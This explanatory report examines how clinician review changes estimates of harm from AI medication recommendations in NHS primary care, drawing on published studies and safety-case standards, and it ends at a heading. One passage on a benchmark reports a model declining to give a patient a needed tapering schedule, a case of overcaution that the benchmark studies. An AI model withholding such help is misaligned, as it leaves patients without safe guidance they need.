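# Clinician review and the harm from AI medication recommendations

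## Medication review by AI and the two ways to state its harm

A medication review is a structured check of all a patient's medicines for risks, gaps and drugs the patient no longer needs. In England, pharmacists and doctors carry out these reviews for the National Health Service (NHS). Researchers have begun to test whether large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can do part of the work by reading a patient's record and recommending changes. Some of those recommendations are wrong, and whether a wrong one harms a patient depends largely on whether a clinician notices the mistake before the prescription changes.

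Harm from medicines is common even without AI. The Scottish Government's *Polypharmacy Guidance* puts the worldwide prevalence of this harm at 1 in 20 and traces 53% of the harm to the ordering or prescribing stage.

### What a review asks, and who has time to ask it

NHS England's *Structured medication reviews and medicines optimisation* describes the structured medication review (SMR) as a conversation in which clinician and patient work as equal partners. NHS England's *Network Contract DES 2026/27 Part A Guidance* (2026) lists the questions: what each medicine is for and whether the record says so, whether the patient still needs and wants it, whether it is working, whether the side effects or interactions outweigh the benefit, and whether the clinician should add anything. Priority goes to people in care homes, people on ten or more medicines, people with severe frailty, and people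 on drugs that often feature in errors or cause dependence. The AI in the case below skipped the question about what each medicine is for, which can look like paperwork.

Most of this work falls to clinical pharmacists, who work alongside GPs (family doctors) rather than in a shop. Agwunobi, Seeley and colleagues (2025) surveyed 120 of them in 2023 for *Understanding structured medication reviews delivered by clinical pharmacists in primary care*. About 62% were independent prescribers, who can stop a medicine on their own authority. Nearly half said a review usually took 21 to 30 minutes, and telephone reviews were the most common. Lack of time was the obstacle they raised most often. One pharmacist wrote that almost every practice they worked for expected a review to take no more than 15 minutes, however many medicines the patient took.

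There are too few of these pharmacists, and NHS England accepts that their capacity determines how many patients are offered a review. In *Impact of structured medication reviews on prescribing in English Primary Care*, Sheppard, Bateman and colleagues (2026) found 635,698 eligible patients aged 65 or over in the records of 783 practices. Only 12.9% of them had a review between April 2020 and September 2022. The rate is probably higher now, because those were pandemic years and the service was new. Agwunobi and colleagues cite NHS statistics showing 3.1 million review appointments in the year to March 2024. But the NHS has since withdrawn the financial incentives for doing reviews.

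A review also doesn't guarantee that anything gets fixed. Sheppard and colleagues found that between 12.5% and 40% of potentially inappropriate drug combinations, depending on the type, were gone three months after the review. Some of the rest may have stayed for good reasons that can't be seen in coded records. Danny Bartlett, clinical lead at the Kent, Surrey and Sussex Primary Care School, gives another explanation in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *SMRs cut prescribing of potentially inappropriate medicines by up to 40%*. He says shallow reviews often miss what needs changing, and the practice then reauthorises the medicines for a year.

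AI developers hope to fill this gap. In *Developing an AI-Assisted Tool That Identifies Patients With Multimorbidity and Complex Polypharmacy*, Abuzour, Wilson and colleagues asked clinicians and patients what they would want from such software. Clinicians said that reviews took a long time to prepare and that information was scattered across records. They wanted help finding the patients at greatest risk and spotting interactions and prescribing gaps, but they did not want more pop-up alerts. An AI reviewer is attractive because clinicians are in short supply, but those same clinicians would have to check its work.

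### From the record to a changed prescription

Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) describe one such AI reviewer in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*. They ran it on patient records from Cheshire and Merseyside. The reviewer used gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. For each patient, the model received a chronological text file of diagnoses, current and past medicines, test results, hospital episodes, and measurements such as weight and blood pressure. All of this came from codes, the standard labels that staff attach to events in a record. The data contained no free-text notes, where a doctor might explain why she chose a particular drug. The model could not consult a drug reference book or guideline, or ask for more information.

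It returned a summary of the patient, a list of issues, each with its evidence, and a proposed intervention. It also gave a yes-or-no answer on whether the patient needed an intervention, with a probability for that answer. The researchers instructed it to favour firm proposals, counting "Stop diltiazem" as an intervention but not "Review cardiac medications".

Normand and colleagues went no further than having a clinician grade these outputs, so no patient's treatment changed. In a working practice, where the NHS's usual arrangements for reviews applied, the path to the patient would look roughly like this:

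1. The AI reads the coded record and produces its issues and its proposed change.
2. A pharmacist or doctor reads the proposal, ideally next to the full record, including letters and notes that the AI never had.
3. The clinician talks to the patient, and sometimes to a GP or a hospital specialist.
4. Someone with authority to prescribe alters the prescription, and the patient starts, stops or changes the drug.
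5. The practice follows up, with blood tests or another appointment if the change calls for them.

The number of people who review a proposal varies widely. In the survey by Agwunobi and colleagues, 74% of the pharmacists who could not prescribe said they would talk to a GP when they recommended stopping a medicine, compared with 30% of those who could prescribe. For many patients, then, the pharmacist at step 2 is the only person who checks the proposal.

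### One patient, three outcomes

One failure that Normand and colleagues describe involves a 76-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation (an irregular and often fast heartbeat) and heart failure (in which the heart pumps less well than the body needs). She takes warfarin to prevent clots and was recently prescribed verapamil, 160 mg three times a day. The AI flagged verapamil as unsuitable for someone with heart failure and recommended stopping it immediately.

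The concern was real. emc's *Verapamil 40mg/5ml Oral Solution*, a page of UK product information, lists uncompensated heart failure (roughly, heart failure that is not under control) as a reason not to give the drug, and warns that verapamil can bring on or worsen heart failure. Patient.info's *Heart failure management* summarises 2018 advice from NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the NHS, to avoid verapamil when the heart pushes out too little of its blood with each beat (a "reduced ejection fraction"). The published case gives neither the woman's ejection fraction nor how well controlled her heart failure was, so it is hard to say how strong the objection was for her.

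The AI did not establish why she was taking verapamil. The drug has three main uses: lowering blood pressure, treating angina, and controlling fast heart rhythms, which includes slowing the heart in atrial fibrillation. The clinician who graded the case took it to be for heart rate, the natural reading for this patient. Her dose makes that slightly less certain. She takes 480 mg a day, but emc lists a maximum of 360 mg a day for adults with rhythm problems and mentions 480 mg only for blood pressure. This is another reason to ask why she takes it before changing the prescription.

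The instructions may have played a part in the mistake. They included "Stop verapamil immediately" as an example of a good answer, for a patient who was also taking a beta-blocker (another drug that slows the heart). One case can't show whether the example influenced the model, but Normand and colleagues accept that their demand for decisive action may have contributed to overconfident answers.

If the practice carries out the advice without anyone reading it first, the woman stops her verapamil at once. If the drug was holding her heart rate down, the rate will rise and strain her failing heart. She could become breathless and end up in hospital. The warfarin would still protect her against clots, but it would not slow her heart. Of the 178 failures in the study, the grading clinician classed only this one as potentially severe. Stopping verapamil suddenly can also be a mistake in itself,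 since the product information on emc for a slow-release version advises gradual withdrawal after long-term treatment. Her prescription was recent, so losing control of her heart rate is the bigger worry.

Suppose instead that a pharmacist reviews the recommendation before anyone acts on it and asks what the drug is for. She finds the reason in a hospital letter, checks the woman's pulse and most recent heart scan, and rings the specialist team. NICE's *Chronic heart failure in adults* (2018) already makes primary care responsible for sharing changes with that team. The team may well agree that verapamil should be stopped. A beta-blocker is an obvious replacement, because NICE recommends one for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction. But verapamil and some beta-blockers can compound each other's effects on the heart, so the team would have to plan the switch. The woman would then probably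 be safer than if the AI had flagged nothing. Simply deleting the recommendation would be a poor way to correct it, since the patient would stay on a drug that may be making her heart failure worse.

In the third version the pharmacist approves the advice without checking. She has fifteen minutes and a long list of medicines. She reads that verapamil is unsuitable in heart failure, remembers that this is true, and accepts the change. The patient gets the same treatment as with no reviewer, except that the record now shows a clinician's approval. This is easy to imagine because the AI's stated reason is correct. Looking it up would confirm it but would not tell the pharmacist what the verapamil was for. In the survey by Agwunobi and colleagues, only two-thirds of pharmacists said they always check hospital letters or discharge summaries for a review. However, the Scottish Government notes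 that primary care prescribers can be reluctant to alter a drug that a hospital or specialist started, and that reluctance might save the patient if a cardiologist had started the verapamil.

### Names for what happened

*Unreviewed harm* is the harm to expect if every AI recommendation took effect with no one checking it. *Residual harm* is the harm that still reaches patients after clinicians have reviewed the recommendations. The difference between them depends on the *catch rate*, the share of wrong AI recommendations that the reviewer stops or corrects before anyone acts on them. As a hypothetical example, if 100 patients just like this woman received the same advice and their pharmacists caught it 90 times, the other ten would stop verapamil abruptly, and the residual harm would be about a tenth of the unreviewed harm. If the pharmacists caught nothing, the two would be equal. In real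 caseloads the proportion is less exact, because errors differ in how much damage they do and how easy they are to see.

The pharmacist who accepted the advice because it sounded right showed *automation bias*, the tendency to accept what an automated system reports, or fails to report, without enough independent checking. The definition covers both because an AI reviewer can fail in two ways. An *error of commission* is a harmful or unsuitable action that the AI recommends, such as stopping verapamil at once. An *error of omission* is a needed action that the AI fails to recommend. In several cases, the system that Normand and colleagues tested failed to flag that a patient on methotrexate, a drug used for rheumatoid arthritis and other conditions, was missing the folic acid that should go with it. A human reviewer has to notice an omission unaided, and a catch rate calculated from wrong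 recommendations doesn't count the omissions she misses. The verapamil advice involved a little of both kinds of error, since the AI also failed to recommend finding out why the woman was taking the drug.

To grade how bad an error is, Normand and colleagues adapted a scale from the World Health Organization (WHO) with five categories:

- None: no symptoms, and no treatment needed.
- Mild: slight or short-lived harm that needs little or no treatment.
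- Moderate: the patient needs additional treatment or suffers permanent harm.
- Severe: the patient needs life-saving or other major treatment, or suffers major lasting harm.
- Death: the error causes the patient's death or hastens it.

The same error can get different grades on this scale, depending on what the grader assumes happens next. If the grader assumes a careful pharmacist will review the verapamil advice, its harm might be graded "none". Normand and colleagues had their clinician judge the likely outcome if the recommendation went ahead "without further review", so the grade of potentially severe describes unreviewed harm and doesn't depend on how good the pharmacists were. Developers tend to present these tools as support for a clinician who makes the final decision, as Abuzour and colleagues do with the tool they are designing. Anyone who calls such a tool safe because a clinician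 decides is making a claim about residual harm.

How much harm from wrong AI recommendations still reaches patients after clinician review depends on how often clinicians catch the errors. The leading estimate does not assume that clinicians catch errors, but people who argue for deployment usually assume they do.

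## What published harm estimates assume about review

The best-known estimate of the harm that AI medication advice could do comes from Normand and colleagues' December 2025 study, the source of the verapamil case. An experienced clinician graded the AI's failures by the "likely outcome if the System's recommendation were implemented without further review". On that basis, about nine in ten failures would have caused no harm or only mild harm, one failure might have caused severe harm, and none would have caused death.

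The researchers could only grade errors that a clinician had already noticed, so these results don't quite measure harm without review. The results also are not evidence that a pharmacist's check works.

### The 277 patients

Normand and colleagues had coded records for 2,125,549 adults. They set aside 200,000 of these people for testing and picked 300 for a clinician to examine. A purely random 300 would have contained few difficult cases, so they deliberately enriched the sample:

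- 100 patients had matched a prescribing safety indicator, a computer rule that searches records for a known hazard, such as verapamil in someone with heart failure.
- 100 matched no rule but resembled the first group in age, sex, number of prescriptions and contact with their GP.
- 100 came from the wider population that matched no rule. The AI had flagged half of them as needing a change and had passed the other half.

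After dropping 23 patients with unusable data, the researchers had 277. The sample is far from typical, because only about 0.14% of the test population matches one of the eight properly working rules at any given moment (two other rules contained coding mistakes). The researchers used the last group to estimate that, across the whole population, the AI would flag 46.3% of adults and about 90% of those flags would be right. They did not make a similar estimate for the harm grades, which therefore describe only the sample.

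An average adult would probably face fewer errors than the patients in the enriched sample, because the AI did worse on complicated patients. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average score was 0.83 for people on four medicines or fewer and 0.65 for people on 15 or more. But the NHS prioritises structured reviews for patients who tend to be frail or on many medicines, and for them the enriched sample may be a better guide than a random one.

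The researchers also needed someone to decide the right answer for each patient, because the records did not contain it. They had hoped to use the codes that clinicians enter after a medication review. But medicines changed at nearly the same rate within three months whether the codes indicated a problem (30.8%) or no problem (30.2%). The computer rules were not good enough either. Of 73 patients who had matched a working rule, the clinician thought 22 needed no action on the hazard it flagged, although all six patients with heart failure who took verapamil or the related drug diltiazem did need action.

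So the standard became the judgement of one clinician, a medication safety specialist who had not helped build the system. In October and November 2025, this clinician reviewed every patient, looking at the AI's answer and the same coded record the AI had received.

### From a perfect score to under half

The clinician decided that 206 of the 277 patients had a problem that needed action and that 71 did not. The AI flagged all 206, a sensitivity of 100%. It correctly did not flag 59 of the other 71, a specificity of 83.1%. Both figures overstate its performance because they measure only whether it detected that something was wrong.

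Of the 206 patients who needed a change, the AI identified every issue correctly for 121. For another 57 it mixed real issues with mistaken ones, and for the remaining 28 it listed only real issues but missed at least one. Among the 121, it proposed a correct intervention for 71, a partly correct one for 46 and a wrong one for four. It therefore gave a fully correct answer for about a third of the 206 patients. Adding the 59 patients for whom it correctly proposed no change gives 130 fully correct outputs, or 46.9% of the sample.

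Normand and colleagues then counted 178 failures in the flawed outputs, across 148 patients. They sorted these into five types, most of which involved misjudging the patient's situation rather than getting a fact about a drug wrong.

These results use a single answer per patient, and the answers were not stable. When the researchers ran the model ten times on the same records, the gap between a patient's best and worst score averaged 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 14.2% of patients got highly consistent answers. Another run might have produced different advice for the woman on verapamil. This variation should roughly average out over 277 patients for common, minor errors, but it may not for rare, serious ones. A second run could easily have produced either no severe cases or three.

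### Checking the harm grades

The published grades are 48.3% no harm, 43.5% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm, plus the one potentially severe case and no deaths. Normand and colleagues describe these as grades for each failure, which should mean 178 grades, but the percentages don't fit that total and fit 147 exactly.

| Grade | Published result | Count if the total is 147 | Nearest count if the total is 178 |
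|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 71 (48.3%) | 86 (48.3%) |
| Mild | 43.5% | 64 (43.5%) | 77 (43.3%) |
| Moderate | 7.5% | 11 (7.5%) | 13 (7.3%) |
| Severe | 1 case | 1 | 1 |
| Death | 0 cases | 0 | 0 |

The only total up to 178 that reproduces all three percentages with a single severe case is 147. This may be the number of patients whose output was less than fully correct (277 minus 130), although it is one short of the 148 patients in the failure count, and the mismatch has no obvious explanation. The clinician probably gave one grade per patient. This is an inference from arithmetic, which the researchers' data could confirm or refute.

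If the grades apply to patients rather than to individual failures, 12 of the 277 people in the sample (4.3%) received advice that could have led to moderate or severe harm. A patient with two failures would have only one grade, and readers couldn't tell which failure it was based on.

The absence of deaths is limited evidence of safety. If 2% of flawed outputs were fatal, a sample of 147 would still contain no deaths about one time in twenty, so by the usual statistical standard the study cannot rule out a rate of about 2%. (This treats the 147 as a random draw, which they were not.) The true rate is probably much lower, since the clinician graded 135 of the 147 as harmless or mild, but even a low rate can matter. If one flawed output in a thousand were fatal, a study of this size would find no deaths 86% of the time. At that rate, a service that carried out a million reviews a year, with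 flawed advice in half of them and nobody checking, would cause about 500 deaths a year.

Another problem is that the grading instruction asks for the likely outcome, and the likely outcome of many dangerous mistakes is no harm. In one of the published cases, the AI advised starting apixaban, a drug that prevents clots, for a patient with atrial fibrillation without first assessing the patient's risk of bleeding. Most patients who start apixaban this way would be fine and some would benefit, but a few could bleed badly. A grader could therefore reasonably choose "none" or "mild" for this error, even though the average harm across a thousand such patients might be considerable. An estimate of unreviewed harm has to include the few who bleed badly. A better scheme would grade the probability and severity of harm separately.

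The grades also depend heavily on the grader's judgement, because "moderate" covers anything from an extra course of treatment to permanent injury. A second grader would at least show how much the grades vary from one person to another, but Normand and colleagues used a single expert and published no check of agreement. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians used the same WHO categories to grade deliberately bad advice, and a second clinician independently graded 114 of the items to check agreement.

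They are also cautious about their result because medication review mostly means adjusting long-term treatment, which may offer fewer ways to cause catastrophic harm than emergency prescribing or triage. The mild grades may reflect the task more than the safety of the model. They would give a hospital little evidence that the same model could prescribe safely in its emergency department.

### The reviewer inside the estimate

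An error was counted in the harm statistics only if the clinician recognised it. Errors the clinician accepted were recorded as correct advice and never graded. So even the estimate of harm without review depends on how well one reviewer caught mistakes, which nobody measured.

There are two reasons to think the clinician missed some errors. First, the clinician saw only the coded record, so they could not have known that a recommendation was dangerous if the evidence was only in a hospital letter. Second, the clinician read the AI's conclusions before reaching a verdict, which can pull the verdict towards those conclusions (anchoring). Normand and colleagues accept that this probably inflated agreement.

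The researchers tried to estimate how much anchoring raised the clinician's agreement with the model. They reasoned that an independent clinician should not agree with the model more often than the model agrees with itself. In repeated runs, the model again flagged patients it had flagged at first 96.4% of the time, but again passed patients it had passed at first only 62.9% of the time. The researchers applied the first rate to the 206 patients with a problem, which gives 198.6 expected agreements, and the second to the 71 without one, which gives 44.7. The total is 243.3 out of 277, or 87.8%, which they call a self-consistency ceiling. The clinician actually agreed with the model's yes-or-no answer for 265 patients, or 95.7%. They treat the difference of 7.9 percentage points, about 22 patients, as the minimum effect of anchoring.

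A model can agree with an independent clinician more often than it agrees with itself. Suppose a model gives the right yes-or-no answer for any patient 90% of the time and makes its mistakes at random. A perfect and fully independent clinician would agree with each run 90% of the time, but two runs would agree with each other only 82% of the time (81% when both are right and 1% when both are wrong). By the same calculation, a model that agrees with itself 87.8% of the time could be right about 93.5% of the time. That leaves roughly two percentage points for anchoring to explain, and this difference is within the study's margin of error (92.6% to 97.5%).

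So the calculation does not establish that anchoring happened or set a minimum for it. The repeated runs are more suggestive. On the run that the clinician saw, the AI passed 59 patients as needing no change, and the clinician agreed about every one. Yet when the model was rerun on patients it had passed, it raised a concern more than a third of the time. Normand and colleagues take these later concerns to be mostly spurious, and they may be right. But some may have been genuine, and the clinician may have been reassured because the AI raised no concern on the first run. If so, the perfect sensitivity is partly an artefact. A second clinician could test the two explanations by judging the same 59 records without seeing the AI's answer.

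The calculation is also limited to whether a patient needed a change, whereas most of the failures concerned which issues the AI raised and what it proposed to do about them. A clinician who reads a plausible explanation for stopping a drug may be more easily swayed on these matters than on whether a change is needed.

How far this distorts the harm estimate depends on which errors the clinician missed. If the clinician caught four out of five flawed outputs, for example, the true number would be about 184, and 37 of them would have no harm grade. There is no reason to assume that those 37 would be mild. If a specialist who was looking for mistakes missed them, a pharmacist with fifteen minutes for the whole review would probably miss them too, so the estimate is least informative about the errors most likely to reach patients.

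The researchers had one person examine 277 patients in detail rather than several people examine fewer patients blind. They had practical reasons for this. Only clinicians who already had access to the Cheshire and Merseyside data could take part, and that access ended less than a month after the final version of the system was ready. The design was sensible for studying how such systems fail, but it makes the harm rate less reliable.

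### NOHARM and the harm of doing nothing

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a much larger project, similarly leaves out the reviewer but counts harm differently. It uses a benchmark built from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford Health Care had sent to specialists. The July 2026 version has 100 cases from ten specialties, plus ten reworded variants of each. Medication is only part of the content, which also includes tests, referrals, procedures, advice to patients and follow-up.

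For each case, the researchers listed actions a doctor might plausibly take, about 42 on average. Three physicians independently rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means the doctor should take the action, and leaving it out counts as an error of omission. A rating of 3 or less means the doctor should not take it, and recommending it counts as an error of commission. Errors are severe for actions rated 1 or 9, moderate for 2 or 8, and mild for 3 or 7, again using the WHO definitions. Actions rated 4 to 6 are debatable and get no harm grade. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe; otherwise it drops one level.

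In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma has had a serious reaction to an infusion of nivolumab and wants to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and bringing in her oncologist and an allergist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro advised a slower infusion, with protective drugs beforehand, which Wu and colleagues present as the weaker answer. An AI grader compares each answer with the physicians' list. Its judgements agreed with those of individual physicians about as closely as the physicians agreed with one another.

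Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that look up medical literature before answering. They report the potential for harm from "direct application" of the recommendations, meaning that a doctor does what the AI recommends and nothing else. On that assumption, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases had the potential for severe harm, depending on the system. The four clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

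The benchmark also includes an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing. Doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the AI systems. Wu and colleagues conclude that anyone worried about harm from AI should ask what the alternative is. This is a fair challenge to the NHS study, where the clinician graded the harm of following bad advice but not the harm of leaving 206 patients with an unresolved problem. Inaction is also a realistic alternative, since Sheppard and colleagues found that most eligible older patients in England had no structured medication review between 2020 and 2022.

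The comparison with an adviser who recommends nothing is less favourable to the weakest systems than it looks. Such an adviser can only make errors of omission, so 37% is also the share of cases in which a severe omission was possible. A system that reaches 24.6%, mostly through omissions, must have missed something critical in a large part of those cases. Without the AI, the doctors who sent these questions would also have asked a specialist, as they in fact did, rather than doing nothing.

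The difference between the NOHARM range and the single severe case among the 277 NHS patients (0.4%) does not show that medication review is ten or fifty times safer. The NOHARM cases are hard enough that a doctor had asked for help. Each case offers dozens of chances for error, and one severe error is enough to count the whole case. The two studies also treat omissions very differently.

### What counts as leaving something out

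NOHARM assumes "direct application", meaning that the doctor carries out every recommendation and adds nothing. Most of the severe harm in NOHARM comes from assuming that the doctor adds nothing. If the AI recommends the right antibiotic but does not mention when the patient should come back, the benchmark assumes that nobody will tell the patient, though many doctors would do so unprompted. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that many omissions concerned advice and follow-up, and that their AI grader was strict, often marking implied actions as missing. They also warn against reading their percentages as the rate at which real patients would be harmed.

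The NHS study has almost the opposite problem. Its grader imagined someone carrying out the AI's recommendation. When the AI failed to notice that a patient on methotrexate lacked folic acid, there was no recommendation to carry out, so the grader could only imagine the patient continuing as before, which may not seem like harm done by the AI. Normand and colleagues did count missed issues as failures, but their instruction works much better for wrong recommendations than for missed issues. This probably explains some of the gap between the two studies' severe-harm rates.

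*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) shows how much a harm estimate can depend on how omissions are scored. The benchmark scores commission and omission separately over 60 scenarios, most of them questions from patients, in which a cautious answer could itself be dangerous. Claude Opus averaged 0.16 out of 3 for harm by commission and 0.79 out of 4 for harm by omission, so scoring only bad advice would have missed most of what was wrong with its answers.

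But the omission scores depended heavily on the scoring procedure. In one scenario, a patient has ten days of alprazolam left, no doctor willing to prescribe more, and a risk of seizures if the drug stops suddenly. The model would not give a schedule for tapering the dose, but it explained the danger and suggested ways to get an emergency prescription. One AI grader, following a detailed clinical protocol, scored this as a substantial omission. A second grader used a rule that is lenient towards answers that direct the patient to real help. It found no omission harm in 477 of the 551 responses where the first grader had found some. Two physicians who applied the lenient rule agreed with the second grader about as well as they agreed with each other, so Gringras attributes the difference to the rule rather than the grader. Estimates of the share of AI harm that comes from omissions are therefore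 hard to interpret without knowing the scoring rules.

### Newer models, and a missing repeat

The NHS grades are for gpt-oss-120b, a freely downloadable model from August 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. The more than eightfold spread between the best and worst systems in NOHARM suggests that the choice of system matters a lot. A current model would probably produce fewer flawed reviews. It is harder to guess whether the remaining flaws would be milder, because a better model might eliminate the easy mistakes and leave the obscure ones.

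The obvious way to find out would be to repeat the NHS grading with a current model, but the closest 2026 evaluations measure other things. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* (Huang, Sun and Liu, 2026) compared how many problems five chatbots detected in 100 prescriptions from the question bank of a Chinese pharmacists' competition. Scoring against the official answers avoids anchoring, but competition questions are tidier than real cases. *RxEval* (2026) uses records from an American hospital to test whether models choose suitable medicines, and reports that even leading models overlooked documented allergies. Overlooking an allergy could have trivial or fatal consequences, and a score for correct choices does not distinguish between them.

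*Coupled Graph–Policy Distillation for Personalized Medication Safety in Older Adults with Multimorbidity* (2026) comes closer to a harm estimate in its test of a medication-safety system. Clinicians compared pairs of outputs without knowing which system had produced which, and a majority vote decided whether a case contained a potentially unsafe recommendation. Hiding the source stops clinicians from favouring the new system, but they can still anchor on a finished plan because they read it before forming a view of their own.

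Some estimates leave clinicians out of the grading as well. In *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026), one AI model answered medical questions, and then it and four other models scored the answers on seven kinds of harm, including harm to privacy and finances. An answer counted as critical if the median of the five scores passed a chosen threshold on at least one kind of harm. By this measure, 13.4% of answers to one set of exam questions and 2.9% of answers to a set of research questions were critical. The method is easy to repeat for each new model, but a critical rating is far from a prediction that a patient will need treatment.

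Researchers often measure harm before review and then recommend review as the remedy. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, a study of ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning, is an example. Raters found a high potential for harm in 8 of 256 records by DeepSeek, 5 of 256 by ChatGPT and 2 of 256 by physicians. The study recommends that a senior physician check every AI-written record before it becomes official. That is sensible, but the figures don't show how many of the 13 AI records with a high potential for harm a senior physician would have stopped.

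### Harm counted after a clinician has acted

Other studies include the clinician from the start. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* compared pharmacists working alone with pharmacists who could see an AI's assessment. Pharmacists detected 55% of the problem prescriptions alone and 98% with the AI, with essentially no increase in false alarms. This is an encouraging result for pharmacists and AI working together, but the study did not assess how much the missed errors would have harmed patients.

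Researchers less often count harm both before and after the clinician's decision. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians examined 1,469 consultations at clinics in and around Nairobi where staff could ask an AI for advice. The panel judged the advice actively harmful in 115 consultations, or 7.8%. Clinicians followed the harmful advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, so it reached the final notes of 67 consultations, or 4.6% of the total. Follow-up found no patient injured by it.

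Each of those figures could honestly be reported as the system's harm rate. The 7.8%, like the NHS and NOHARM estimates, describes what the AI recommended. The 4.6% is closer to residual harm, and it shows that clinicians removed some, but fewer than half, of the harmful recommendations. The zero counts only detected injuries. With only 67 chances to observe one, it is compatible with harm in about 4% of the cases where clinicians followed harmful advice.

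An estimate made after review describes what happened, but it is hard to apply elsewhere. The 67 cases reflect particular staff, patients and software, and an English pharmacist with a different workload might stop more of the errors, or fewer. Estimates made before review apply somewhat better across workplaces, provided that the model, its instructions and the records it reads stay the same. Neither kind can replace the other, and someone who has only an estimate made before review still needs to know how many errors clinicians catch and whether they catch the serious ones.

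Counting actual injuries would avoid the need to imagine outcomes, but serious harm from any one review is rare. Even for medication reviews in general, *A Narrative Review of Medication Optimisation in Older Adults with Polypharmacy* finds more consistent evidence of better prescribing than of fewer deaths, falls or hospital admissions. Research on AI advice has the same difficulty. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 9,691 patients at the same network of clinics. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI help and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not, a difference that was not significant after statistical adjustment. Independent reviewers attributed none of the 33 deaths and hospital admissions to the AI. However, simulations after the first results suggested that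 detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

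## How a safety case counts clinician review

NHS England expects anyone who makes or deploys health software to produce a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For an AI that reviews medicines, the argument will almost certainly include a line such as "clinician reviews recommendation before action". That line is in effect a claim about the catch rate, though the writer doesn't have to give a number.

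### The maker's case and the practice's case

Two NHS standards govern the work, DCB0129 for the maker of the software and DCB0160 for the organisation that uses it, such as a GP practice or a hospital trust. Under both, a clinical safety officer oversees the process. *Clinical Risk Management Procedure* (2023), from TEWV, an NHS trust in north-east England, has the usual sequence. Staff identify hazards in a workshop, estimate and evaluate the risks, consider possible controls, weigh clinical risk against benefit, and put the controls in place. In a hazard log, they record each way the system could cause harm and its risk before and after controls. In the safety case report, they then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

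The versions in force in late 2026 are DCB0129 version 4.2 and DCB0160 version 3.2, both from 2018. NHS England accepts in its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* that these standards do not adequately address the risks of AI. A public consultation on revising them ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to the agency's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

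The DCB standards have less legal force than many people in the field assume. Hadi Shahidipour, a regulatory specialist at NHS England, calls them mandatory in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (2026), but the review documents describe a duty to "have regard to" the current versions. Parliament has since created powers to make compliance compulsory, including for IT suppliers, and NHS England will probably use those powers for future revisions.

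Shahidipour explains that the standards cover medical software that forms part of a health IT system, such as an interaction checker inside a hospital's prescribing system, but not standalone software. An AI reviewer built into a GP record system would therefore need a safety case under DCB0129, while the same model on a separate website might not.

Where the standards do apply, the maker must give the deploying organisation its safety case report and a list of the controls it is transferring. Clinician review is bound to be one of these, since only the practice can staff it. Such transfers are routine. The *Clinical Referral clinical safety case report*, which concerns electronic referrals rather than AI, identified 34 potential hazards and classed nine as matters for whoever implemented the system. Transferring clinician review is a problem because the maker may lower a risk score based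 on work it will never observe. The practice then receives the lower score and may not ask what its own staff must do to justify it.

### Scoring one hazard

A safety case rates each hazard by severity and likelihood. On the scales in the NHS's *111 Referral Standard*, the death of one patient, or a permanent life-changing disability, is "major". A severe injury to one patient who should recover in the short term is "considerable". Likelihood runs from "very high" (almost certain) through "medium" (possible) and "low" (could happen, but won't in the great majority of cases) to "very low" (negligible). A grid combines the two ratings into a score from 1, which needs no further action, to 5, which is unacceptable.

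The sample entry below is for the hazard "AI recommends stopping a drug that is needed". The cause could be the same as in the verapamil case, where the AI did not establish why the patient was taking the drug. The worst plausible outcome is more serious than in that case, because another patient might stop taking an anti-clotting drug and have a disabling stroke. The ratings are illustrative, and the scores come from the grid that NHS hazard logs commonly use.

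| | Before controls | After "clinician reviews before action" |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Major | Major |
| Likelihood | Medium | Very low |
| Score | 3 | 2 |
| Meaning | Undesirable; acceptable only if further reduction is impractical | Acceptable if further reduction is impractical or costs more than it is worth |

Review doesn't change the severity, because a stroke is just as bad when a pharmacist has approved the change that led to it. The whole improvement in the score therefore comes from a lower likelihood. If review lowered the likelihood only from medium to low, the score on this grid would still be 3. To reach 2, whoever writes the log has to claim that review makes the harm close to negligible. A reviewer who stops half of the wrong recommendations would not reduce the likelihood that far, and in the Nairobi clinics described earlier, clinicians kept fewer than half of the AI's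 harmful recommendations out of the final notes.

The choice of severity affects how good the reviewer has to be. Suppose the author expects the verapamil patient to recover after a stay in hospital and so rates the hazard "considerable". A fall in likelihood from medium to low is then enough to lower the score from 3 to 2. The same pharmacist, catching the same share of errors, would be an adequate control in one log but not the other.

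The likelihood categories have no numbers attached, and their definitions don't specify whether they apply to one review or a year of reviews. If one review in 10,000 ended in serious harm, "very low" would seem fair for a single patient, but a service that carried out a million reviews a year would seriously harm 100 people in that time.

The meaning of "before controls" is also unclear. In its *Review of the DCB 0129/0160 standards part 6* (2025), Safehand, a consultancy that trains clinical safety staff, complains that organisations fill in these columns in very different ways. The standards require the initial risk to take account of existing controls, but never properly define an existing control. Safehand itself counts ordinary clinical practice, professional training and the limits set by the product's intended purpose. For a tool meant to support a clinician's decision, the initial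 risk could therefore already take account of the clinician's review. Listing "clinician reviews before action" in the log as an additional control would then count that review twice.

Normand and colleagues' grader assumed no further review, so their estimate is evidence for the first column only if that column excludes clinician review. An author who uses the estimate should say so in the log.

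### What the review line assumes

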